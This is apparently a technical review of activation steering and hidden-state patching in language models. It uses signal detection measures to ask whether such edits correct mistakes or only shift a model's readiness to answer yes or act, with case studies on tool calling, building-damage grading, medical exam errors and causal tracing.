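The persona experiments suggest that steering can push answers toward those of a persona rather than toward a particular word. The persona's answer was yes for half the statements and no for the other half. A vector that only favoured the word "yes" would have raised agreement with the persona on the first half and lowered it on the second, leaving the average about the same. Instead, the average rose with the steering strength. A vector that pushed answers toward the truth in the same way would correct both wrong yeses and wrong noes, and attempts to correct errors by steering are in effect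 searches for such a vector.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, a standard tool in the psychology of perception, provides a way to distinguish a push from better discrimination. Call a question a yes-case if its right answer is yes and a no-case if it is no. The hit rate H is the share of yes-cases that the model answers yes. The false-alarm rate FA is the share of no-cases that it also answers yes. Sensitivity (d′) and criterion (c) are then

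d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½(z(H) + z(FA))

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1. The formulas assume that the evidence for yes follows a normal distribution in each group, with the same spread. If so, d′ is the distance between the two groups' averages, in units of the spread, and c is the distance of the model's threshold from the midpoint between them. A positive c means the model needs more evidence to answer yes.

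Suppose a model answers 500 yes-cases and 500 no-cases, with a hit rate of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 10%. The table shows the results when a researcher pushes all the margins toward yes just far enough to bring c to 0, and then repeats the push. The last row shows an edit that fixes 28 answers and breaks none.

| | Hits | False alarms | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 300 | 50 | 75% | 1.53 | 0.51 |
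| One push | 389 | 111 | 77.8% | 1.53 | 0 |
| Two pushes | 450 | 200 | 75% | 1.53 | −0.51 |
| Selective edit | 322 | 44 | 77.8% | 1.72 | 0.49 |

The first push fixes 89 answers and breaks 61. The second fixes another 61 and breaks another 89, which returns accuracy to 75%. A uniform push keeps the questions in the same order by margin, so d′ stays the same. With equal numbers of yes-cases and no-cases, accuracy is highest at c = 0, and no uniform push can raise it above 77.8%.

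The selective edit in this example fixes 22 misses and 6 false alarms. It reaches the same accuracy as one push but changes 28 answers instead of 150, a difference readers would miss if a paper reported only accuracy. There is also no limit of this kind on how many of the remaining 222 mistakes a better selective edit could fix.

### Steering the decision to act

Real models can also have similar accuracy but make opposite errors. On When2Call, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini have balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64 (the average of a model's accuracy on requests where it should call a tool and on requests where it shouldn't). Gemma rarely calls a tool, even when it should, while Phi calls one for most requests, including many where it shouldn't. Pushing a model toward calling tools is therefore more likely to help Gemma than Phi.

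The value of c on a benchmark like this depends on its particular mix of examples, so values from different benchmarks aren't comparable. Dong and colleagues therefore built a test in which a rule computes the strength of the evidence. Each of its 1,880 questions describes something in an abnormal state and asks whether using a certain tool would be wise. The state is a whole number, with 0 as the goal, and the tool raises or lowers it by a number of steps. The evidence for using the tool is how much closer to the goal it brings the state:

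evidence = |state| − |state + effect of the tool|

| Tool | Very dry room (−2) | Dangerously wet room (+3) |
|---|---|---|
| Humidifier (+2) | 2 − 0 = +2, yes | 3 − 5 = −2, no |
| Industrial dehumidifier (−3) | 2 − 5 = −3, no | 3 − 0 = +3, yes |

All four questions require the same knowledge about the tools and the room, and for a given tool the answer depends only on the state. Fitting a curve to the share of yes answers at each level of evidence gives the model's sensitivity, which is the steepness of the curve, and its criterion, which is the point where the curve crosses 50%. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, 18 of the 21 models whose criterion the researchers could determine well answered yes less often than the rule warranted.

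To build a steering vector, they trained a probe to predict each model's own yes and no answers to these questions, without using the correct answers. They then added the vector while five models responded to the When2Call requests. They used the strength that moved c furthest toward calling while keeping d′ within 25% of its original value.

| Model | c before | c after | Change in accuracy (points) |
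|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | −0.18 | −0.32 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.5 |
| gemma-2-9b | +0.78 | +0.59 | +0.2 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | +0.39 | −0.13 | −3.2 |
| phi-4 | −0.30 | −0.33 | −3.8 |

Qwen3-8B and phi-4 already called tools too readily, so a further push would probably hurt them. Mistral-Small-24B's criterion, c, moved closer to 0, which should have raised its accuracy but didn't, so the edit must also have made the model less sensitive.

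In three of the five models (Qwen3-8B, gemma-2-9b and Mistral-Small-24B), the vector shifted c at least three times as far as random vectors of the same size, so its direction mattered. In Qwen3.5-27B it shifted c no further than random vectors did. The small shift in phi-4 disappeared when the researchers chose the strength on half the requests and measured the effect on the other half. In a wider set of 16 models, 11 moved significantly toward calling, but only 4 of those also passed the checks against random vectors and against vectors for related behaviours such as refusal.

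Matching random vectors to the real ones by size is a lenient test, because a random vector of that size may barely move the margin between yes and no. Dong and colleagues used a stricter test in a related experiment, where they trained four models to imitate steered copies of themselves, which built the shift into the weights. They enlarged eight random vectors to try to change the margin as much as the real vectors did. Four barely moved the criterion, and the other four made the model give the same answer to every question. A large disturbance alone evidently doesn't produce an orderly shift toward acting.

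The retrained version of Qwen3-8B shows what such a shift does. The test used 354 pairs of questions, each pair about one tool in a state where using it was right and another where it was wrong. Retraining raised the margin for yes on both questions in every pair. The question whose right answer was yes had the higher margin in 69% of pairs before retraining and in 68% to 69% afterwards. Among questions that the original model had answered no, the retrained one consistently said yes to 220 of the 286 where yes was right. It also said yes to 137 of the 311 where the tool would have made things worse.

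Whether a push helps therefore depends mostly on where the model starts. Across five benchmarks, steering the five original models toward acting clearly lowered balanced accuracy on 12 of the 25 model-benchmark pairs and clearly raised it on 2. When the researchers instead used 50 labelled examples to choose the direction and strength for each pair, accuracy fell on 1 pair and rose on 5. They also used 50 examples to choose a constant to add to the log odds of the answer token, without editing the hidden state. This did at least as well as steering on 19 of the 20 pairs where it was possible, as expected if steering on these tasks amounts to a constant shift.

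On yes/no questions where "yes" means acting, a greater readiness to act looks the same as a preference for the word "yes". To separate them, Dong and colleagues reversed the question. If asked "Is using the tool a mistake?", a model that is readier to act should say "no" more often. In the four retrained models, most of the shift toward acting became a shift away from it when the question was reversed, so it was mainly a preference for "yes". But that preference didn't explain the whole shift in the two models they tested further. On two benchmarks that don't use "yes" as an answer, these models moved further toward acting than versions trained only to favour "yes".

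### Fear and damaged buildings

Pushing answers one way can be useful when one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. In *FearCaut-Qwen*, Zhou (2026) studied a model that grades buildings green, yellow or red from photographs taken after an earthquake, where red means unsafe. Of 65 test buildings, 37 were unsafe. The model marked only 10 as red, and all 10 were unsafe.

Because fear makes people more cautious, Zhou tried a fear vector. It was the model's average hidden state on frightening photographs minus its average on neutral ones, with pictures of disasters and damaged buildings filtered out. With half of this vector added, the model marked 28 of the 37 unsafe buildings red, along with 10 of the 28 others. When the same amount was subtracted, it marked none red. With a random vector of equal size added, the model marked only two more unsafe buildings red than it did unedited,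 and with a happiness vector only one more.

In signal detection terms, c fell from 1.35 to −0.16 and d′ from 1.52 to 1.03. The fall in d′ is less certain because the unedited model had no false alarms. Since z(0) is infinite, the calculation adds half a case to the count, and with only 28 safe buildings, the first value of d′ depends heavily on this correction. Either way, there is no sign that the model became better at telling unsafe buildings from safe ones. Someone in charge of inspections might gladly accept 10 false alarms to find 18 more unsafe buildings, but that choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

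Zhou also tried lowering the threshold on the model's output probability of red until it marked the same number of buildings, 38. This gave a d′ of only 0.53. Zhou presents this result as the practical case for editing hidden states, but by the same formulas, steering found just three more unsafe buildings than the lower threshold did (28 versus 25) in one small test.

If the advantage is real, it may come from the system's two-stage design, which the tool-calling experiments lack. The model first writes a description of the damage, then grades the building from that description, using similar cases and inspection rules for reference. Steering only the first stage produced 94% of the increase in unsafe buildings found. An edit at that stage changes the description used for grading, so its effect can easily differ from building to building.

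### Criterion and sensitivity don't separate perfectly

Even a manipulation meant to change only the criterion can change sensitivity a little. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tested whether six language models could tell if German texts were written by a human or an AI, both before and after the training that turns the models into assistants. The prompt stated that either 20% or 80% of the texts came from an AI, which should make the models more or less likely to answer "AI" by the same amount for every text.

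The criterion moved in 48 of 72 comparisons, always in the expected direction. In the other 24 it couldn't move because the model gave nearly every text the same answer. But d′ also changed reliably in 28 of the 72, sometimes up and sometimes down. In the 14 comparisons where the models' answers varied enough for a clean test, the criterion moved reliably every time and d′ moved reliably in 3. The size of the shift was nearly uniform across texts in the original models but varied widely in most of the assistants, so assuming a constant shift may be less safe for the models people actually use.

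Some apparent changes in sensitivity are artefacts of the formula for d′. On QuestBench, which tests whether a model can tell if a problem contains enough information to solve it, retraining Qwen3-8B to imitate its steered copy raised d′ by 0.72, a large increase. But Dong and colleagues also calculated how often a random yes-case has a higher margin than a random no-case, which doesn't depend on the threshold, and this fell by 0.012. The formula for d′ assumes that the evidence has the same spread in both groups. Here the spreads differed, so moving the threshold was enough to change d′. Laubrock computed d′ from the order of the margins, so a moved threshold can't explain the changes in that study.

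A shift of criterion also can't explain a d′ below zero, which means that the model orders the cases backwards. After assistant training, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on newspaper texts, because it tended to give human texts a higher margin for "AI" than it gave AI texts. Adding the same amount to every text's margin can't reverse this order.

Patching can change the order of the texts. Laubrock ran summaries of textbook chapters through two versions of the Apertus model, from before and after its first stage of assistant training. The earlier version had a d′ of 0.43 and the later one −0.04. Copying the earlier version's hidden states at layer 16 into the later version, only at the question that follows the text, raised d′ to 0.41. Unlike a fixed vector, this edit inserts a different state for each text, so it can push the answers to different texts in opposite directions. But a d′ of 0.41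 is still poor, and improving the order doesn't necessarily correct many answers, since these models often gave almost every text the same answer.

### Use and selectivity are separate questions

Whether an edit pushes answers or corrects them doesn't show whether the model uses the representation that the edit changed. All four combinations are possible:

| | Later computation reads the edited value | Later computation doesn't read it |
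|---|---|---|
| Directional | Raising a verb's preference for the "to" form, which makes that form likelier in the next sentence | Adding a constant to the logit for "yes" |
| Selective | Writing the right sign into a quaternion run that has lost track of it | Adding that constant only where a separate classifier expects a wrong "no" |

The verb example comes from *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*. The model uses its representation of a verb's preference, but raising that preference pushes every sentence toward the same form, even when another form would be better.

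The quaternion example is a possible application of the edit by Shih and colleagues, who did not run this experiment. Their edit adds the difference between two average states, so it changes nothing when the model already holds the right value. It would be selective only because the researcher knows the right value in each case.

In the last cell, the selectivity comes from a gate, a rule for when to edit. Zhou describes one such system, AutoSteer, in which a probe triggers a refusal only when it detects a risky input. Dong and colleagues' rule for choosing a push from 50 examples includes a cruder gate, which makes no edit on a benchmark where the model's criterion is already close to zero.

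In the worked example with 1,000 questions, the first push fixed 89 answers and broke 61. If a classifier gates the push, allowing it on a random 90% of the yes-cases and 10% of the no-cases, the edit fixes about 80 answers and breaks about 6. The push hasn't changed, so the improvement comes from the classifier, which could have answered all the questions with 90% accuracy by itself.

The fear vector is hard to place in the table. It clearly pushes the grades one way, but Zhou didn't show that the model normally uses anything like fear when it grades buildings. Switching off 256 neurons that the model needs to recognise fear in photographs hardly changed the building grades, although the vector may act through other parts of the network.

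## Does steering correct a model's mistakes?

In the most direct tests so far, adding a fixed vector to the hidden state did not reliably correct a model's mistakes. It changed many answers, but it made correct answers wrong about as often as it fixed mistakes, and sometimes far more often. The clearest gains came from systems in which a separate classifier chose which answers to edit, and the classifier may account for much of the improvement.

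### Errors that a probe can detect

A model that reasons step by step may answer a question correctly on most attempts and wrongly on a few. These errors look like good candidates for steering because the model can find the right answer. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied them in Llama-3.1-8B using multiple-choice questions from medical exams. The model answered each training question ten times. If at least six answers were right, Liu labelled the wrong ones "overthinking", a term meant only to name the pattern. These made up 31% of all wrong answers.

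A linear probe on the hidden state at the end of an answer distinguished these errors from right answers with 81.5% accuracy at the best layer. Distinguishing them from other kinds of error was harder. A probe did so with 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common class.

Liu then tried 29 combinations of vector, layer and strength on 1,273 new questions. Some vectors were differences of means and others were probe weights, and some edits covered several layers. None of the 29 reliably raised accuracy. There was also no reliable gain in smaller sets of tests on a Qwen model and on science questions. The table shows three of the steering results and two other edits. The counts in the first three rows are approximate because they are calculated from percentages Liu reports.

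| Edit | Fixed | Broken | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vector for all kinds of error | 125 | 279 | −154 |
| A separate vector for each kind of error | 142 | 144 | −2 |
| The same, with vectors taken from the end of the prompt | 155 | 135 | +20 |
| Erasing the overthinking direction | 131 | 177 | −46 |
| A learned nonlinear edit | 140 | 104 | +36 |

The second edit lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points, although it flipped nearly 290 answers. In the runs that Liu examined in detail, steering changed 38% to 56% of all answers, including changes from one wrong option to another. Under the harmful settings, steering broke 2 to 3.6 correct answers for every wrong one it fixed, and the model's answers drifted toward a single option, which is a shift of criterion with more than two options.

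Some of these flips are probably due to chance. The model chose its words with a little randomness, and its accuracy without any edit varied between 64.0% and 67.4% from run to run. Overthinking errors are by definition ones that another attempt would usually avoid, so an edit that only made the model try again would fix many of them. It would also break some right answers. When Liu had the model answer each question ten times and took the most common answer, accuracy rose by 7.4 points, more than with any of the edits.

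Only the learned edit in the last row produced a statistically significant gain. It is a small neural network that takes the hidden state at layer 16 and computes a change to add to it. Liu trained it to move the states of overthinking errors toward the average state of right answers, with a penalty for changing the states of answers that were already right. Unlike a fixed vector, it can move the states of different answers in different directions. It halved the distance between the two groups' average states, but accuracy rose by only 2.8 points because the edit made about three right answers wrong for every four wrong answers it corrected.

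### Entangled with reasoning, or needed for it?

Liu proposes that an error a probe can detect can still resist correction because the direction marking it is entangled with the model's reasoning, meaning that the model also uses that direction to work out the answer. On this account, a probe can pick out the error, but an edit along the same direction changes both the information about the error and the reasoning.

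About 88% of the overthinking vector (measured by squared length) lies along a direction that all the kinds of error share. The figure is below 1% for a vector that makes the model refuse requests, which did steer the model successfully with the same code. Erasing the overthinking direction lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, so the direction has some role in producing right answers. When Liu erased ten random directions one at a time on 300 of the questions, accuracy rose by an average of 0.3 points.

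The same results also fit a rival explanation, in which the model needs the direction to reason correctly. For example, the direction might track how well the evidence supports an answer. A probe could then use it to predict mistakes, but raising its value on every question would not supply the missing evidence, and erasing it would remove information that later layers use.

Liu accepts that the data can't distinguish between the two accounts. The case for entanglement is also weaker than the 88% figure suggests. The shared direction is the average difference between right and wrong answers, so the overlap shows only that overthinking errors look like other errors. The evidence that the direction overlaps with the reasoning itself is the damage from editing it, which both accounts predict. If the entanglement account is right, a sufficiently flexible edit should be able to change the failure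 signal without changing the rest. The small gain from the learned edit is weak evidence that this is possible.

Timing may also matter. At the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer, the probe could barely recognise questions that would lead to overthinking (54.4%, with chance at 50%). The signal appears while the model writes its answer, so it could be a result of reasoning that has already gone wrong. If so, changing the signal would not correct the reasoning that produced it.

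Whatever explains the signal, people can use it to filter a model's answers. Liu used a probe for correctness to withhold the 40% of answers that looked least reliable. The remaining answers were unchanged, and their accuracy was 72.3%, a gain of 5.5 points.

### More than one way to be wrong

When a question has several possible answers, an edit can move the model from one wrong answer to another, which leaves accuracy unchanged. Li and Li (2026) designed tests around this problem in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, using all four responses that the When2Call benchmark allows: call a tool, ask for missing information, answer directly, or decline.

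Li and Li sort a model's mistakes into error channels. Each channel pairs the right action with the wrong action the model took, such as "should have declined, but called a tool". The common channels differ between models, so they find them from each model's mistakes on training data and build a separate steering vector for each channel.

A classifier called the router decides when to use a vector. It reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt and estimates whether the current decision is an error of a given channel. It is trained on errors from that channel and on correct decisions. If the estimate exceeds a threshold, the model processes the request again with the channel's vector added at an earlier layer. Otherwise, the original decision stands.

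Li and Li then make two separate checks. The destination check asks how many of the errors that moved reached the right action. The preservation check asks how many right decisions the edit broke. On 548 test requests, the router for Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, fired on 293 decisions, with these results:

| Before the edit | Right afterwards | Same wrong action | A different wrong action |
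|---|---|---|---|
| 200 wrong decisions | 107 | 47 | 46 |
| 93 right decisions | 41 | – | 52 |

The edit fixed 107 wrong decisions and broke 52 right ones, a net gain of 55. Accuracy on the whole test set rose from 48% to 58%. But when the edit changed a wrong action, the new action was also wrong almost a third of the time, and the edit broke more than half of the right decisions it was applied to. Li and Li repeated the procedure with five random seeds, some of which also led to different settings. The net gain stayed between 53 and 67, while the number of broken decisions ranged from 16 to 52.

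One of their examples shows how the same change can be good, useless or harmful. In three requests about flights, the edit made the model ask the user for more information instead of calling a flight-search tool. The first request left out the departure city, so asking was right. The second was a question about a flight's status that the model should have declined, so the edit replaced one mistake with another. The third already contained everything the tool needed, so the edit replaced a right decision with a wrong one.

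### Broken out of how many?

The damage to Phi-3.5-mini can look moderate or severe, depending on the denominator. The 52 broken decisions are

- 9.5% of all 548 requests,
- 19.7% of the 264 decisions that were right before the edit,
- 55.9% of the 93 right decisions that the router sent to be edited.

The second figure measures how often the whole system spoils a right decision, while the third measures how often the edit spoils the right decisions it is applied to. A selective router can keep the second figure low even when the third is high. If a router had touched only 10 of the 264 right decisions and the edit had broken all 10, the second figure would be 3.8% and the third would be 100%.

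This distinction affects the study's main positive result. Li and Li ran a stricter test on three further models, using one channel (the model called a tool when it should have declined) and ten conditions fixed in advance. The conditions included that more than half of the errors that moved had to reach the right action, and that the edit could break at most 5% of all right decisions. Both had to hold even at the unfavourable end of a 95% confidence interval.

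| Model | Errors that reached the right action | Errors that moved to another error | Right decisions touched | Right decisions broken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38 | 14 | 6 | 0 | passed |
| Qwen3-4B | 37 | 27 | 50 | 1 | not passed |
| Gemma-2-9B | 17 | 10 | 11 | 1 | not passed |

When the edit changed a wrong action, the new action was right 73% of the time in Qwen3-8B, 63% in Gemma-2-9B and 58% in Qwen3-4B. For the last two models, the confidence interval extended below 50%, so Li and Li declined to call the result a repair. They stress that they had too little evidence, which doesn't show that the edit can't work.

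Qwen3-8B passed, and none of its 211 right decisions became wrong. But the router had applied the edit to only 6 of them, so the true rate of damage to edited decisions could still be as high as 39%. Li and Li calculate that showing the rate is below 5% would require at least 59 edited decisions without a single failure, and none of their models comes close to that number. They state that a pass covers the model's right decisions as a whole, not the edited ones specifically. The result shows that the router rarely exposes this model's right decisions to the edit, but it provides little evidence of what the edit would do to them.

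### Is it the edit or the gate?

When a gate controls an edit, the net gain depends on four quantities:

net gain = (wrong answers touched × share fixed) − (right answers touched × share broken)

The gate determines how many wrong and right answers the edit changes, and the edit largely determines what share of the wrong ones it fixes and what share of the right ones it breaks. For Phi-3.5-mini, the edit fixed 53.5% of 200 wrong answers and broke 55.9% of 93 right ones, a net gain of 107 − 52 = 55 correct answers. The edit was slightly more likely to break a right answer than to fix a wrong one, but the gain was positive because the gate selected more than twice as many wrong answers as right ones.

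Li and Li report comparisons that help separate the two contributions. In one, they switched the router off, which for Qwen3-8B meant editing every request on which the model had called a tool, including 176 on which calling was right. In another, they kept the router but added a fixed amount to the model's output scores instead of editing the hidden state. The last row of the table was calculated rather than tested, and shows what would have happened if the system had declined whenever the router fired.

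| Method | Qwen3-8B: fixed | broken | Qwen3-4B: fixed | broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Router and hidden-state edit | 38 | 0 | 37 | 1 |
| Hidden-state edit, no router | 42 | 29 | 37 | 6 |
| Router and shift in output scores | 37 | 2 | 44 | 6 |
| Router and automatic refusal | 72 | 6 | 118 | 50 |

In Qwen3-8B, the router prevented all the damage and lost only 4 fixed decisions. In Gemma-2-9B and Qwen2.5-7B, it reduced the net gain, from 17 to 16 and from 94 to 79, because it also withheld some useful edits. In a separate run of Phi-3.5-mini, switching the router off turned a net gain of 62 into a net loss of 32.

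The edit also contributed something. With the same router in Qwen3-8B, no random vector of equal size moved more than 8 errors to the right action, compared with 38 for the real vector. But random vectors also produced gains in some of the earlier experiments. The net gain from a random vector was 14 in Phi-3.5-mini, and in Mistral-7B random vectors averaged a gain of 29, compared with 12 for the real vector. Since a random vector contains no information about the right action, these gains probably arise because the router selects mostly wrong decisions, so almost any change can correct more decisions than it can spoil.

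The shift in output scores is a more demanding comparison for the hidden-state edit, and neither method was consistently better. In Qwen3-8B, the shift changed 21 errors into other wrong actions and the edit changed 14, a difference that could be chance. In Qwen3-4B, the shift fixed more decisions but also broke more. The similarity is not surprising, because Li and Li built the vector for these models by averaging the directions in which small changes to the hidden state most raise the score for declining relative to the score for calling a tool. The edit is therefore close to an indirect way of changing those scores. Dong and colleagues found a similar result without a gate. Adding a constant to the output did at least as well as steering on nearly all their tests.

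Automatic refusal would have had a higher net gain than any of the edits, at 66 for Qwen3-8B and 68 for Qwen3-4B. The router had already identified most of the errors, and the name of the channel indicated the right action. In Qwen3-4B, the hidden-state edit added selectivity. It changed 64 of the 118 errors, fixing 37 of them, but only 1 of the 50 right decisions. A weak edit can be this selective without detecting errors if wrong tool calls tend to have smaller margins than right ones and therefore flip first.

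### Gates for useful doubts and close calls

A router acts before the model answers, while a gate acts repeatedly during a long piece of reasoning. Experiments with such gates had less success. Liu used a correctness probe to decide at each token whether to steer. On 300 medical questions, steering without the gate fixed 39 answers and broke 63. The best gated version fixed 45 and broke 37, which is not a statistically significant gain. One difficulty was that Liu had trained the probe on finished answers. On unfinished ones, it predicted that the model was more likely wrong than right at 93% of tokens, so a gate based on that prediction steered nearly all the time.

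In *VERS*, Vitenko (2026) tried to shorten a model's reasoning without losing the useful parts. Models that reason at length often stop to check their work, typically in a paragraph that begins with a word like "Wait". VERS adds a vector at paragraph breaks that makes the model continue instead of checking. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, it cut the text that Qwen3-1.7B generated by 45.8%, and accuracy fell by 0.8 points. On the hardest level of another set, MATH-500, accuracy fell by 8.2 points, possibly because the vector also suppresses checks that would have caught a mistake.

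To identify those checks, Vitenko made the model give an answer before and after each one. Only 1.8% of checks turned a wrong answer into a right one. In another 41%, the answer was right both times, and in most of the rest it was wrong both times. A probe could predict at a paragraph break whether a useful check was about to start, with an AUC of 0.84. This means that a break before a useful check scored higher than a randomly chosen other break 84% of the time.

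This probe predicted useful checks quite well, but Vitenko found no benefit in using it as a gate that switched steering off when a useful check seemed likely. On 400 hard problems, accuracy with the gate was 1.0 point lower (95% interval −2.7 to +0.6) than with a system that skipped steering at the same share of paragraph breaks, chosen at random. The gate also saved less text (20.1%, compared with 29.5%).

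Part of the difficulty is that useful checks are rare. Suppose 18 of 1,000 checks are useful, and a gate flags three quarters of the useful ones and a quarter of the others, which is roughly what an AUC of 0.84 allows. The gate will flag about 14 useful checks and 246 others. This explains why most of the checks a gate flags aren't useful, but not why the gate did no better than chance at preserving accuracy. Steering may change the later hidden states enough to make the probe unreliable, or something other than missing checks may have caused the loss of accuracy. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these possibilities.

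Changing the vector didn't help either. Vitenko built one from redundant checks only, hoping that it wouldn't affect useful ones, but it was nearly identical to a vector built from useful checks (cosine 0.98 to 0.99). The hidden state seems to represent the start of a check in much the same way whether or not the check will find anything. Reversing the original vector at a low strength nearly doubled the number of paragraphs expressing doubt, from about 29 to 53 per answer, but accuracy did not improve (−0.6 points, with an interval from −3.5 to +2.3). Vitenko reports changes in accuracy but not how many answers were fixed or broken, so a small change could hide many of both.

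A third type of gate needs no trained classifier. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* studies models that read images and sometimes change their answer after a trivial change to the picture, such as a slight shift in exposure. Its method, Flip-Direction Steering, collects pairs of images that got different answers after such a change and finds the directions in which the model's hidden states differ most between the two images. While the model writes an answer about a new image, the method reduces the hidden state's component along those directions, but only when the two most probable next tokens are close in probability.

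Among tokens where the altered image changed what the model wrote, 93.0% had a gap of less than 0.3 between the top two probabilities, compared with 11.7% of other tokens. But the other tokens were about 32 times as numerous, so a gate that opened whenever the gap was below 0.3 would open for roughly 2,600 of the first kind and 10,300 of the second. A small gap shows that the model is undecided, though it may still be right. A router instead tests for a particular error, which also indicates which way to push.

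The method aims to recover the model's answer to the original image, whether or not that answer was right, so the results don't measure correction. On a set of science questions, Gemma-3-12B's original answers were right only 47.8% of the time. For science questions whose images had altered exposure, the method recovered 64.5% of the changed answers in Qwen3-VL-8B and kept 87.9% of the unchanged ones. In Gemma-3-12B, it recovered 50.0% and kept 69.1%.

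These percentages have different denominators, so the net effect depends on how many answers had changed before the edit. With Qwen's figures, the edit restores more answers than it disturbs only if at least 16% had changed, since 64.5% of 16 is about the same as 12.1% of 84. With Gemma's figures, the threshold is 38%. In the study's comparisons, both the choice of directions and the gate improved the balance between recovery and preservation, but a method that works on the output probabilities again came close. For photographs with a smudged lens, it recovered 66.3% of Qwen's changed answers, the same as the hidden-state edit, and kept 93.0% of the unchanged ones, compared with 94.0% for the edit.

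### Turning wrong answers into refusals

An edit that can't supply the right answer might still stop the model from giving a wrong one. Kazei (2026) tested this in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* with 784 factual questions. Qwen3-1.7B answered 235 correctly, declined to answer 147, and gave confident wrong answers (confabulations) to the other 402.

Kazei looked for a refusal direction with a probe, with a sparse autoencoder, and by optimising a direction to produce refusals. The three directions were 50 to 81 degrees apart, but pushing the hidden state along any of them, by no more than its own length, made most confabulations begin like refusals, usually with "As". Only about a third of these answers went on to be refusals. In the rest, the model went back to making up an answer.

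Kazei tested what the edit contributed by forcing the model to begin with the same opening words without editing the hidden state. About a third of the answers again became refusals, so the edits had no more effect in this model than forcing the opening words. Gemma 2 2B completed 87% of the refusals it began when the vector added to the hidden state was longer than the hidden state itself, but only 30% to 40% when the vector was smaller.

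Steering in the opposite direction turned most refusals into confabulations, while correct answers stayed correct. The model evidently did not hold the missing answers in a form that the edit could bring out. Kazei concludes that the direction controls how the model begins its answer, not what information it has. The unedited model's refusals support this. All 147 were on questions about events after its training data ended, and nearly all such questions name a year. The date seems to trigger the refusal, rather than any detection that the answer is missing.

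Qwen3-1.7B's hidden state also held little extra information about whether its answer would be right. Before the model wrote its first word, a probe on that state predicted correctness only about 2 points better than a classifier that used features of the question, such as its subject and expected difficulty. In Llama 3.2 3B, on two other sets of questions, the advantage was more than 20 points. A method that uses the hidden state to choose which questions to refuse would therefore have more information to use in Llama.

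### Errors that share a right answer

Edits did best on tasks where all the errors that a vector targets have the same right answer. Whenever a model calls a tool for a request it should decline, the right action is to decline, so one vector can steer the model in the right direction for all of these errors. Refusals are similar because the same opening works for any question. The remaining problem is to identify the cases that need steering, which a classifier outside the model can do.

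Medical questions have no such common answer. Correcting one overthinking error may require changing the answer from A to C, and correcting the next may require changing it from D to B. A fixed vector could do both only by improving the model's reasoning, and none of the vectors Liu tried did this reliably. Similarly, the vector in VERS can change how often a model checks its work, but more checking did not lead to more right answers.

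The learned edit is the main exception. It worked without a router, so a classifier choosing the cases could not easily explain its gain. The errors it fixed did not all have the same right answer, so a push toward one option could not easily explain the gain either. The gain of 2.8 points is smaller than most of the gains on tool decisions, such as the 10 points for Phi-3.5-mini, but if it holds up in repeated runs, it will be better evidence that an edit can correct a model's reasoning.

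## Does a hidden state copied from a correct run restore the correct computation?

Copying a hidden state from a correct run into a failing one, known as patching, often restores the right answer. It is much harder to show that patching also restores the computation behind that answer, and most experiments so far can't distinguish between these outcomes. Patching has an advantage over the fixed vectors that did so poorly on medical questions, because the copied state can come from a run on the same question.

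### Measuring how much comes back

To measure the repair, researchers calculate how much of the margin between the failing run and the successful donor run the patch brings back:

restoration = (patched margin − failing margin) / (successful margin − failing margin)

A value of 0 means the patch recovered nothing, and 1 means it recovered the whole margin. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) uses the same formula with probabilities instead of margins and multiplies the result by 100.

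Suppose the model gets the penguin question wrong with a margin of −1, but answers a clearer wording of it correctly with a margin of +3. Copying one state from the second run into the first raises the first margin to +1. Restoration is (1 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.5, and the answer changes to yes. If the two margins had been −3 and +1, the same restoration of 0.5 would have raised the first margin only to −1, and the answer would still be no. A patch can therefore restore much of the margin without correcting the answer.

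### Causal tracing

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) made the method widely known under the name causal tracing. Meng and colleagues adapted it from causal mediation analysis, which Vig and colleagues had already applied to language models. They corrupted a run of GPT-2 XL by adding random noise, before the first layer, to the vectors for the subject of a statement, such as the Space Needle. They then repeated the corrupted run, but at one token and one layer they put back the state from the run without noise.

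Over 1,000 statements, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Putting back the layer-15 state at the last token of the subject raised that probability by 8.7 points, or 47% of the average loss.

States in the last layers at the last token of the prompt also had a large effect. Meng and colleagues call this unsurprising, since the model is about to make its prediction there. Their new finding was the effect of an earlier site, in the middle layers at the last token of the subject. To find out how this site worked, they restored a clean state while fixing the outputs of the later feedforward blocks at that token to their corrupted values. States restored in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states restored higher up kept most of theirs. Doing the same with the attention blocks produced no such change. The low-layer states evidently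 worked by giving the feedforward blocks the right input, so in this case the patch did restart a later computation, which the size of the recovery alone would not have shown.

The overall pattern may be less dependable than the averages suggest. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) repeated the calculation and found the pattern less stable than Meng and colleagues had reported.

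### Repairing a run and breaking one

A researcher can also copy a hidden state from a failing run into a successful one, which tests whether the successful run depended on the state that was replaced. Copying from a successful run into a failing one instead tests whether one good state is enough to bring back the correct answer while the rest of the run is still damaged.

These are tests of sufficiency and necessity, so a state can pass one and fail the other, as with steering and erasure. Breaking a right answer is also usually easier than producing one, because many more disturbances can do it.

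### When the donor already holds the answer

Copying the last layer's hidden state at the last token always gives a restoration of 1, because that state alone determines the model's next prediction. A donor state from slightly earlier may also contain most of the answer, in which case high restoration doesn't show that the model has recovered any of the steps leading to that answer.

In *When Retrieval Partially Conflicts with Skills*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave models written instructions and a document that partly contradicted them, such as rules for vegan cooking and a classic tiramisu recipe. They then copied hidden states into these runs from donor runs in which the document agreed with the instructions, and measured the change in the margin between valid and invalid answers. In Gemma-3-12B, copying the state from the point where the model forms its answer raised the margin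 by 4.963. Copying the states at the document tokens raised it by 0.465, and copying those at the instruction tokens had almost no effect.

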